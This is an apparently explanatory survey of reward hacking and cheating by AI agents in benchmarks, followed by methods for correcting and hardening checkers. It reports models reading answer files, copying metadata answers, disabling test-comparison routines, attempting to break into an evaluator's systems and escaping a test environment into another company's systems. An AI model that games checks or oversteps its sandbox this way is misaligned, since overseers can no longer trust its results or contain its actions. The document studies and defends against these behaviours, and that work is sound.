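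The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its existing cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. In July 2026, it examined 475 runs for each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the task itself involves breaking in, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, such as attacking the machine that runs the test. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (about 67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another model to flag attempts and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

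In a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, but failed. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) recounts that in the same month, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

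More capable models cheated more in some of these studies but not in others. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on the same tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues and partly because they acted on fewer of those they found. ImpossibleBench found a similar pattern. But AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating among its five models, the two models that cheated least in Thaman's study were among the four most successful at the actual work, and one of the strongest models available has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Capability helps an agent find an exploit, but whether the agent then uses it seems to depend more on how its developer trained it.

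### Why similar models get different rates

How often agents exploit a checker depends heavily on how hard the task is to solve honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues made tasks harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Exploit rates rose with each level of difficulty for most of the five models they tested. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered will therefore show lower exploit rates than one they keep failing, even if the exploits are equally easy to find.

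An explicit prohibition helps, though by very different amounts. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to their tasks:

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such guardrails can sometimes manage the tendency to cheat. The results in the table are consistent with this. But when METR gave o3 similar instructions on one task in 2025, they made almost no difference. o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs even when METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences.

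*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested four increasingly specific warnings against exploits. A general request to avoid exploits cut GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and a warning about an information leak cut it to 5.7%. The rate fell to zero when the instructions ruled out reading solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request, perhaps because the model inferred that there was something to find. It still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the instructions forbade reading the folder that held them. Only the general request is realistic for most benchmarks, since a designer who knew of a specific leak would close it.

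Roth, Samanta and colleagues told models that they would be punished for losing, or replaced. This pressure hardly changed how often the models exploited the games, and the Claude and Gemini models did so slightly less.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count cases where an agent tries to exploit a checker but fails. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It searches for an answer file in 30 of them, opens one in 12 and passes with a copied answer in 8. Its exploit rate is 30%, 12% or 8%, depending on which of these behaviors counts as an exploit.

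*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tasks, takes the broad view and counts failed attempts and probing of the test system. It also flags any web search that names the challenge, even if the agent doesn't download a solution. METR even counted runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist, because METR thought training had probably taught o3 to look for them. CheatBench's rule varies by task. It counts a failed attempt to read a planted proof in one of its mathematics settings but not in the other. The audits of leaderboard runs in the previous section covered only passing runs, so their rates should be lower than the rates in these studies for the same behaviour.

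Definitions differ in scope as well as in strictness. Gray Swan's definition includes harm to other people's work. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The shop's export agent could not cause comparable harm, and neither Thaman's rules nor a log of planted files would cover it. CheatBench's definition includes using code in an interview that forbids it, even if the agent never sees an answer.

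The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions, can matter as much as any of these choices. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's own harness to a general-purpose one, its average rate in nine categories rose from 42% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 52% to 49%. A published rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness and isn't a reliable guide to how the same model behaves in another.

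### Is it cheating if nobody forbade it?

The largest disagreement concerns answer files that the instructions never mention. The folder in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* contains a note identifying the files as reference solutions and tests for validating the tasks. The note contains no request to stay out of the folder, although Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe it as an indication that the agent should not explore there. The log also flags any reading of the files, so an agent that searches every file for a keyword could trigger a flag by accident.

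This arguably isn't cheating. A programmer who joins a project is supposed to read the files in the project folder, and using an existing solution saves the client time and money. Developers train agents to explore their surroundings for the same reason. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the reference solution. Much as a conscientious programmer would, it said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file, so a user who read the report would be no worse off.

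Phan and colleagues reply that people judge plagiarism and fraud by expectations that don't need to be stated. An interviewer doesn't list every way of cheating, and a candidate who copies another candidate's answer can't excuse it by saying the rules didn't mention it. They accept looking up an existing proof when a user simply wants a proof, and object only when the setting makes clear that the agent should work alone. They also argue that a written prohibition would spoil the measurement, because it tests whether the agent obeys an instruction and suggests to the agent that someone is checking.

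Agents sometimes cheat after writing that they should not. In the protein task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look. It opened the file in its next action. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of the runs where they said they might be facing a test of their honesty, compared with 62% of the others.

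The dispute doesn't affect scoring, because a copied answer doesn't show that the agent can do the task. It does matter for predicting how an agent will behave at work, and for that purpose the results with and without a reminder are more informative together than either is alone. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 47% to 4% suggests that it mostly follows a limit once someone states it, so its user has to state it. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 80% after the same instruction, so the lack of a stated rule doesn't explain its behavior.

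## How far do checker errors distort scores, and can they be corrected?

An agent's score is its true success rate plus the share of tasks the checker wrongly passes, minus the share it wrongly fails. An evaluator who knows how often the checker makes each kind of error can calculate the true rate. But agents fail in different ways, so the same checker can make more errors on one agent's work than on another's.

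### Working back from known error rates

Medical screening raises the same problem. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gave a correction. For a benchmark, let TPR be the rate at which the checker accepts correct work and FPR the rate at which it accepts wrong work. Then

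observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The denominator is Youden's index, J. If a checker with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20 passes 60% of an agent's tasks, the agent's true success rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 53%. For the online shop's checker, the formula gives (0.51 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 40%, which is what the experts found.

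Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from an expert-labelled sample, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 5.3% tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

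If the observed rate is below the assumed FPR, the formula gives a negative corrected rate, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judging model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected scores were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of customer-transaction agents. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged none, and no correction could have recovered them from a count of zero.

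### When agents fail in different ways

If a checker has the same error rates for every agent, it shrinks the gaps between them but keeps their order, as long as J is positive. The observed gap is J times the true gap, so with a J of 0.75 a 10-point lead appears as 7.5 points. With different error rates, the order can reverse, as in this constructed example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
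| True success | 50% | 40% |
| Correct work accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong work accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Observed score | 57.5% | 62% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 56% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 40% |

Agent B is worse than agent A but scores 4.5 points higher, perhaps because it exploits the checker or because its mistakes happen to be in areas the tests don't cover. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's false lead to 6 points.

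Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judge models graded exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics, one judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen. On biology, the same judge's J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. A biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

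Using the same checker error rates for every agent avoids collecting expert labels for each new one. This is justified if the checker's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct, but an agent that exploits the checker violates that condition. On Gray Swan's test, the share of runs with cheating ranged from under 1% to over 60% across models, so one false-positive rate is unlikely to fit them all. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, which requires some of the labelling that sharing error rates would avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that also lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs.

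High agreement with human labels does not guarantee a correct ranking either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a checker that agrees with the truth on a share r of attempts can misstate an agent's success rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two agents are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Gaia2's checker matched human labels on 98% of rollouts. Even if it did so for every agent, it could misorder two agents whose true success rates are up to 4 percentage points apart.

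Dorner and colleagues also replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of them right. This badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. If a model answers correctly wherever the judge does, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong, those extra correct answers are marked wrong. If all the models are better than the judge in this way and every question has two options, the ranking reverses completely.

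### Pass rates on exploitable tasks

Such errors could also distort rankings on a public leaderboard, and Rajan looked for signs of them in 134 public SWE-bench submissions, which include results for the 49 tasks on which Rajan had tested exploits. The average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run and 25.7% on the other 21. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the gap was 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in this direction.

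All 130 submissions attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Rajan therefore compared the 28 tasks with 2,000 random sets of tasks that had the same mix of difficulty. At most one random set had as large a gap.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but easier tasks would be a simpler one than weak tests. An attacker can exploit a task only if it can pass the tests, and a task that one model can pass is probably easier for other models too. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks with some patch, right or wrong, including all 28 exploitable ones. The gap for those 32 tasks is almost the same, at 27.1 points. When Rajan drew random sets with the same number of passable tasks, 9% of them had a gap at least as large as that of the exploitable tasks.

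Repeating the attack gave a clearer result. Across three runs, 29 tasks were exploitable at least twice. Their gap was 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of comparable random sets matched it. This suggests that weak tests raise pass rates somewhat, but the evidence is modest. This comparison was the strongest of six that accounted for passability, and it depends on very few tasks, since 35 of the 39 passable ones were exploitable in at least one run.

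The first version of the audit reported a gap of 14.1 points for 14 tasks. Three of those tasks turned out not to be exploitable, and without them the gap was 7.6 points. A quarter of random task sets of similar difficulty had a gap at least that large. These gaps cannot be subtracted from a leaderboard score, because the comparison does not identify which passing patches were wrong.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

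False positives do more damage when an agent gets several attempts. Many systems generate solutions until one passes the checker and then submit it. Suppose that an attempt is right and accepted 10% of the time, wrong and accepted 5% of the time, and otherwise rejected. In this constructed case:

| Attempts allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
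| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A submitted answer is right two times in three, however many retries the system allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this limits accuracy regardless of how much computing is used. They tested models on two collections of short Python problems, using the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to measure true success. Weaker models had a higher share of false positives among the solutions that passed the original tests. Some of these models, even with unlimited retries, could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

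*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses J and the model's own success rate to derive how far retrying falls short of perfect accuracy. The shortfall is larger for weaker agents, which need retrying most. For the shop's checker, it is 29% if the agent truly succeeds in 40% of attempts, and 71% if it succeeds in 10%.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers over a whole benchmark can also grow with the number of retries, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before. This happens because agents pass the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false.

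For example, suppose half the tasks are easy. On those, 60% of attempts are right and accepted, and 2% are wrong but accepted. On the other half, those rates are 1% and 5%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% with one attempt per task to 29% with up to ten. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is three attempts, even if extra attempts cost nothing.

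In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten. When the harm from a false positive was set at four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best limit was at most five for all four models tested. When the harm was set high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

The same effect inflates any score that counts a task as solved if at least one attempt passes. If an agent never solves a task but the checker accepts 5% of its wrong attempts, its pass@1 on that task is 5% and its pass@16 is 56%.

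### Picking the highest score

Another way to use several attempts is *best-of-n* selection, which generates n attempts and keeps the one that a judging model scores highest. With this graded score, a larger n can make the chosen answer worse, whereas more retries on a single task with a pass/fail checker don't change the accuracy of accepted answers.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Suppose honest work never scores above 95 out of 100, while one attempt in a hundred is worthless but scores 100. Best-of-4 would choose a worthless attempt 4% of the time, and best-of-100 63% of the time.

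Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, an evaluator can look for the peak and stop there. HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak, needs attempts with both the judge's score and a true score, so someone still has to establish the true quality of a sample of attempts.

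### Checking a sample by hand

A modest sample can reveal a lot. In another constructed example, experts review 200 randomly chosen passes and find that 30 are false. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05

or roughly 10% to 20%. If the agent's score was 60%, about 51% of its attempts were true passes, give or take 3 points. This still leaves out correct work that the checker rejected. If the experts also review 100 rejections and find that 7 were correct, that adds 7% of the remaining 40%, or 2.8 points, and the estimate of true success becomes about 54%.

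The range narrows slowly as reviews are added. At the same 15% rate, 50 reviews would give a range of about 5% to 25%, and 800 would give 12.5% to 17.5%. Even if reviewers found no false passes in 200 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

These ranges assume that the reviewed passes are independent, which is often untrue for passes on the same task. Zhang points out that a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out over repeated rollouts. In Zhang's audit of false positives, many cases came from the same tasks, which widened the uncertainty range from less than 4 points to about 24 points. The 2,821 cases were about as informative as 65 independent ones, so an evaluator reviewing 200 passes will learn more by spreading them over as many tasks as possible.

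Reviewers should also not see the checker's verdict before they decide. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this may have biased the human labels towards it.

### Combining expert labels with cheap verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large number of automatic verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for research that relies on machine-learning predictions. Applied to a benchmark, the estimate is

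pass rate on unlabelled rollouts − (pass rate on labelled rollouts − true success rate on labelled rollouts)

The part in brackets is the checker's average error. Suppose the shop's agent produces another 10,000 rollouts and the checker accepts 51% of them. On the original 100, the checker accepted 51 and the experts found 40 true successes. The estimated true success rate for the new rollouts is 0.51 − (0.51 − 0.40), or 40%.

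Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes no assumption about which rollouts the checker gets wrong, so exploits do not invalidate it. But the labelled rollouts must be a random sample of the same agent's rollouts, so evaluating a new agent requires new labels.

If the checker is poor, basic PPI can be less precise than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the automatic verdicts by an adjustable weight λ, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives basic PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verdicts are biased.

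The table compares the options for the shop's constructed data, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts.

| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic verdicts only | 11 points | 0.5 points |
| Expert labels only | None | 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 100 labels | Close to none | 6.0 points |
| Basic PPI | None | 4.2 points |
| PPI with the best weight (λ = 0.62) | None | 3.8 points |

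The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate here than ignoring the 10,000 verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the correction to models used as judges, proposes a way of allocating the labels that would narrow the correction's margin of error. The correction is useful mainly because evaluators can reuse the error rates for other agents, but this is safe only if those agents fail in similar ways.

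### How many expert labels a checker can save

With the best weight, combining the 10,000 verdicts with the 100 expert labels gives an estimate as precise as 167 expert labels would give alone. A million verdicts would raise that only to 168, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply their value by more than

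1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdict and true success. They then consider a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most 2. Such a judge can save at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives.

This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Even a checker with fixed error rates becomes less useful as agents improve. If the shop's agent truly succeeded 90% of the time, the checker would agree with the experts on 88.5% of rollouts, and adding its verdicts to 100 expert labels would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 138 expert labels alone.

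The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were often well below the limit. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the multiplier, to slightly above 2 for one model that was somewhat weaker than its judge.

The limit is higher than 2 when checking the work is much easier than doing it, as it can be for software with thorough tests. Dorner and colleagues show that if the checker makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to 2/ε. A checker that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore make 100 expert labels as useful as up to 2,000.

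## Which checks make a checker harder to exploit before it is used?

Correcting scores afterwards requires expert labels for each new agent, and it comes too late for an agent that has already trained on wrong verdicts. Repairing the checker before it is used can avoid both problems. Some useful checks take minutes, while others take hundreds of hours of engineers' time.

### Agents that should score zero

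The easiest check is to run an agent that returns an empty response on every task. Wang and colleagues recommend this in the checklist they published with BenchJack, and they advise designers to treat any score above zero as a fault in the scoring logic. This check would have exposed the rule in τ-bench that passed empty responses.

An agent that gives the same answer to every task is almost as easy to run, and it reveals weak text matching. On WebArena, a single long answer of common values passes many tasks because the checker only looks for the expected value somewhere in the text. An agent that answers at random shows how much of a score could be luck. On yes/no questions, it passes half the time.

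These runs matter more when the checker gives partial credit. In a constructed variant of the online shop's checker, three tests cover the repair, seven cover features that already work, and the score is the share of tests passed. An agent that changes nothing earns 0.7.

These agents can't find a fault that takes any effort to exploit. The shop's real checker would give them all zero but would still pass a patch that hard-codes two dates.

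### Checklists

Zaharia, Stoica and colleagues, who found the τ-bench fault, helped write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. It covers *task validity*, meaning that only an agent with the ability being tested can solve the task, and *outcome validity*, meaning that a pass reflects real success. According to Wang and colleagues, the manual inspections behind the checklist showed that benchmarks overestimated performance by up to 100%.

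Wang and colleagues' own list has 30 yes/no questions, mostly about security. The questions include whether the checker runs outside the agent's environment, whether the scoring program ever calls the validation functions it imports, and whether it leaves crashed tasks out of the total. If an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and crashes the checker on the other 40, leaving out the crashed tasks raises the reported score from 30% to 50%. In the list, Wang and colleagues also tell reviewers to consider, for every input the checker reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

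The questions come from faults that people had already found in other benchmarks, so they can miss a new kind of exploit. They also do little to check coverage, so the shop could pass all 30 and still have no test for currencies. A reviewer has to repeat the work for every benchmark and every revision, which is why Wang and colleagues automated it. They measured what the automated audit found, but not whether designers who use the checklist build better checkers.

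### Moving the checker out of reach

Thaman measured the effect of some of these precautions by adding four safeguards to the Reward Hacking Benchmark, one at a time and all together. The baseline followed common practice, with scoring scripts and leftover metadata close to the agent's input files.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or add a one-off code that must appear in later results | 5.2% |
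| Verify intermediate steps, for example by recomputing them | 4.4% |
| Remove metadata and other files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Run the checker outside the agent's environment, protect its files and reject malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%. The share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed, at 82.8% with the measures and 83.2% without them. Each measure alone removed less than half of the exploits. Their separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the original 6.5, so the measures must overlap in the exploits they prevent.

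In one log-analysis task, o3 copied the answers from a metadata file that belonged to the scoring system. When Thaman removed the folder containing the file, o3 solved the task honestly. Many of the exploits in this benchmark were probably similar shortcuts, since the models could usually do the work. Nobody had told the models to cheat, so the results don't show how well the defences would hold up against a determined attacker.

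Zeng and colleagues tested isolating the checker on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks where they had measured Claude Opus 5's attacks. Their method runs each task's reference solution and records which files it changes. When an agent attempts the task, the method moves only those files to a clean environment, where the checker runs. Isolation alone cut the success rate of the model's attacks from 69.9% to 30.1%, and from 95.4% to 18.3% when published exploits guided them. The success rate for honest attempts stayed about the same, going from 93.1% to 94.4%.

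Isolation reduced Opus 5's success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1% when the model could read the checker's code. An attacker that knows exactly what the tests examine doesn't need to tamper with them, because it can submit work that satisfies only those tests. Isolation fixes misplaced trust in things the attacker can alter, but it doesn't fill gaps in what the tests cover.

How much isolation helps depends on the kind of flaw a benchmark has. On KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics chips, isolation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success without hints from 85.5% to zero. The checker there has to measure running time, and Zeng and colleagues moved the timing out of the agent's process. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, isolation cut Opus 5's success rate only from 90.1% to 62.8%.

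What crosses the boundary also matters. For one software task, the initial list of files covered the whole project folder, so tests written by the agent could replace the genuine ones.

### Hidden and altered tests

An agent can't hard-code answers to tests it can't see. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested checkers on sets of 100 wrong programs. A careless checker, which ran only visible tests and accepted the right text printed on the screen, passed 55 of the 100. Refusing printed text reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. The same researcher designed the wrong programs and the tests, so the zero applies to kinds of mistake that the researcher anticipated.

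Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages. The program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two layouts with such elements, and the hidden tests included 22.

Hiding a test doesn't help if the agent has memorised it, which can happen once a benchmark or its source material is public. Changing the tests so that the memorised answers are wrong solves this problem. The renamed trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles work this way, and Multi-step SWE does the same with public test suites. For example, its checker for a program that processes Ethereum transactions changes the account balances and spending limits in the official tests.

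Changing the inputs can also prevent cheating on speed tests. During development of Multi-step SWE, an encryption function that stored its earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The checker now changes the input on every timed call.

Hidden tests can require something that the instructions never mention, which was one of the main faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. They may also make agents more likely to cheat, since the agents in Thaman's study exploited the checker far more often once they reached a step they could not test themselves.

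### Feeding the checker known answers

A designer can find many of these gaps by running the checker on work whose correct verdict is already known. For the shop, someone could take the full repair and break one requirement at a time. The checker would reject the version that loses the last day of the month but accept the one with the wrong number of decimals, which shows that it needs a test for decimal places.

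*Fuzzing* automates this by generating many altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzed a checker for tool requests, the structured messages an agent sends to call a program. The checker confirmed only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong requests. Also checking the tool's name reduced that number to 374, and then checking the field values reduced it to 187. Three stricter format rules removed the rest. A developer can use counts like these to decide which repair to make first.

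In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) edited 4,990 answers to mathematics questions in ways that had a known effect on correctness. For example, writing 1/2 as 0.5 leaves an answer correct, and adding 1 makes it wrong, so nobody has to label the edited answers. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which were the same software with different settings.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers, even though Xin counted only the kinds of edit that each one claims to handle. For one of them, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Another accepted no whole-number answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and every such answer from 10,000 upwards. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, and

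(10,001 − 10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0001

Its false-positive rate on these answers averaged 16%. The error is systematic and has an exact boundary, although the average alone makes it look like moderate noise.

The test set should include correct work as well as wrong work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gave 80 wrong tool requests to a common open-source validator, which accepted none. But the validator failed to read any of them, so it might also have rejected correct requests in the same form. The study also compared two mathematics checkers on 60 wrong and 40 correct answers. The looser one accepted 10 of the wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none. Neither rejected a correct answer, although the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 answers and the looser one could read 90. The stricter checker could still reject correct answers written in other ways.

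Damaged copies of correct outputs and deliberate attacks reveal different faults in a checker. Rajan made 780 damaged copies of the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, for example by rescaling numbers, adding noise or deleting values. Five of the 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong copies. One checked only each table's row count and lowest value, so it accepted tables with other important results missing. An attacking agent with up to an hour per task had passed none of the 61 tasks it finished, which included four of the five tasks with these faulty checkers. However, damaged copies would not reveal that the agent can access the answer key.

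Rajan repaired four of the five checkers. The fifth accepts a map of a physical property with values that are 34% too high, and repairing it requires a specialist to decide how much error is reasonable. A known-wrong example can show that a tolerance is too loose, but someone still has to choose the right tolerance.

### Repeated attack and repair

The most thorough approach is to have one agent attack the checker, have another repair the flaws it exposed, and then repeat the attack. Wang and colleagues did this with BenchJack as the attacker. A single round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones when it audited the repaired benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

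Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks that had improved: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks in each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld. These four were the most promising candidates, so the result doesn't show how well the loop would work on a typical benchmark.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. They say the four had well-isolated environments, predictable scoring and strict handling of the agent's output, whereas any repair can be bypassed in benchmarks where the agent and the checker share a process. This explanation is plausible but fits their own list of flaws imperfectly. The loop repaired SWE-bench Pro even though poor isolation was one of its main flaws, and SWE-bench Verified had the same main flaw as OSWorld.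 The loop's results count only exploits, so they don't show whether correct solutions still passed.

Zeng and colleagues measured both. To see whether today's models could also prepare checkers for stronger ones, they had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attack and repair the checkers, then tested the repaired checkers with stronger models. They let Luna read the checkers' code to compensate for its weakness. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

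| Stage | Attack without hints | Attack with the checker's code | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated checker | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement against attacks without hints. Repairs account for nearly all of the improvement against an attacker that can read the code, and more than half of their contribution comes from the first two rounds. Luna's access to the code was essential. When Luna didn't have it, Opus 5 with the code still succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts after the full process.

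Repeating the attacks after each repair also helped. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made one repair, with the same safeguards for correct work, the rate with the code visible was 83.3%. In one task, Luna kept disabling or replacing the routine the tests used to compare results. Each repair exposed another weakness, until the checker compared results without any routine the submitted code could alter. After the single repair, the tests still relied on a vulnerable routine, and Opus 5 exploited it in all three of its attempts.

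The hardened checkers are better but far from secure. With the code visible, Opus 5 exploited 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Even without hints it exploited 17.6% of them, and an agent in training may get hundreds of attempts at a task. Hardening had mixed results on other benchmarks. Opus 5's exploit success without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1% on SETA and to zero on KernelBench. Its honest success on SETA fell by five points. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained an agent with the hardened checkers, so their effect on reward hacking during training is unknown.

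### Repairs that reject correct work

A test added to block an exploit can also reject correct solutions. Rajan's audit also examined tests that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some of the faults Rajan traced were programming errors, such as importing code from the wrong place, and one test required the opposite of what the documentation described.

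A judging model did not reliably detect faulty tests. In 92 cases, its verdict was that a test blocked the exploit it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the test on both the correct solution and the exploit, and 30 were wrong. The test rejected the correct solution in 14 cases and accepted both the correct solution and the exploit in 16. In the initial set-up, the judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

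The sample is small, and an older model wrote the tests. Rajan later used the same double check on 324 faulty patches in the training data of an open coding agent, and obtained tests that accept the correct solution and reject the faulty patch for 290 of them. Models can evidently write useful tests to repair a checker, but a developer has to run every test on both correct and faulty solutions.

A test that accepts the reference solution may still reject a different correct one. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, one proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but failed to copy a file that a new solution needed. They caught this because they also required that a model could still solve the task after each repair without seeing the reference. They then dropped three checks together: this requirement, the replay of known solutions and the review of each repair. Opus 5's honest success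 fell to 71.2%, with nearly a quarter of the original honest passes lost, while its attacks with access to the code succeeded only 5.6 percentage points less often.

Stricter tests tend to have this effect because a solution must usually pass all of them. If each of 20 added tests wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, independently of the others, together they reject

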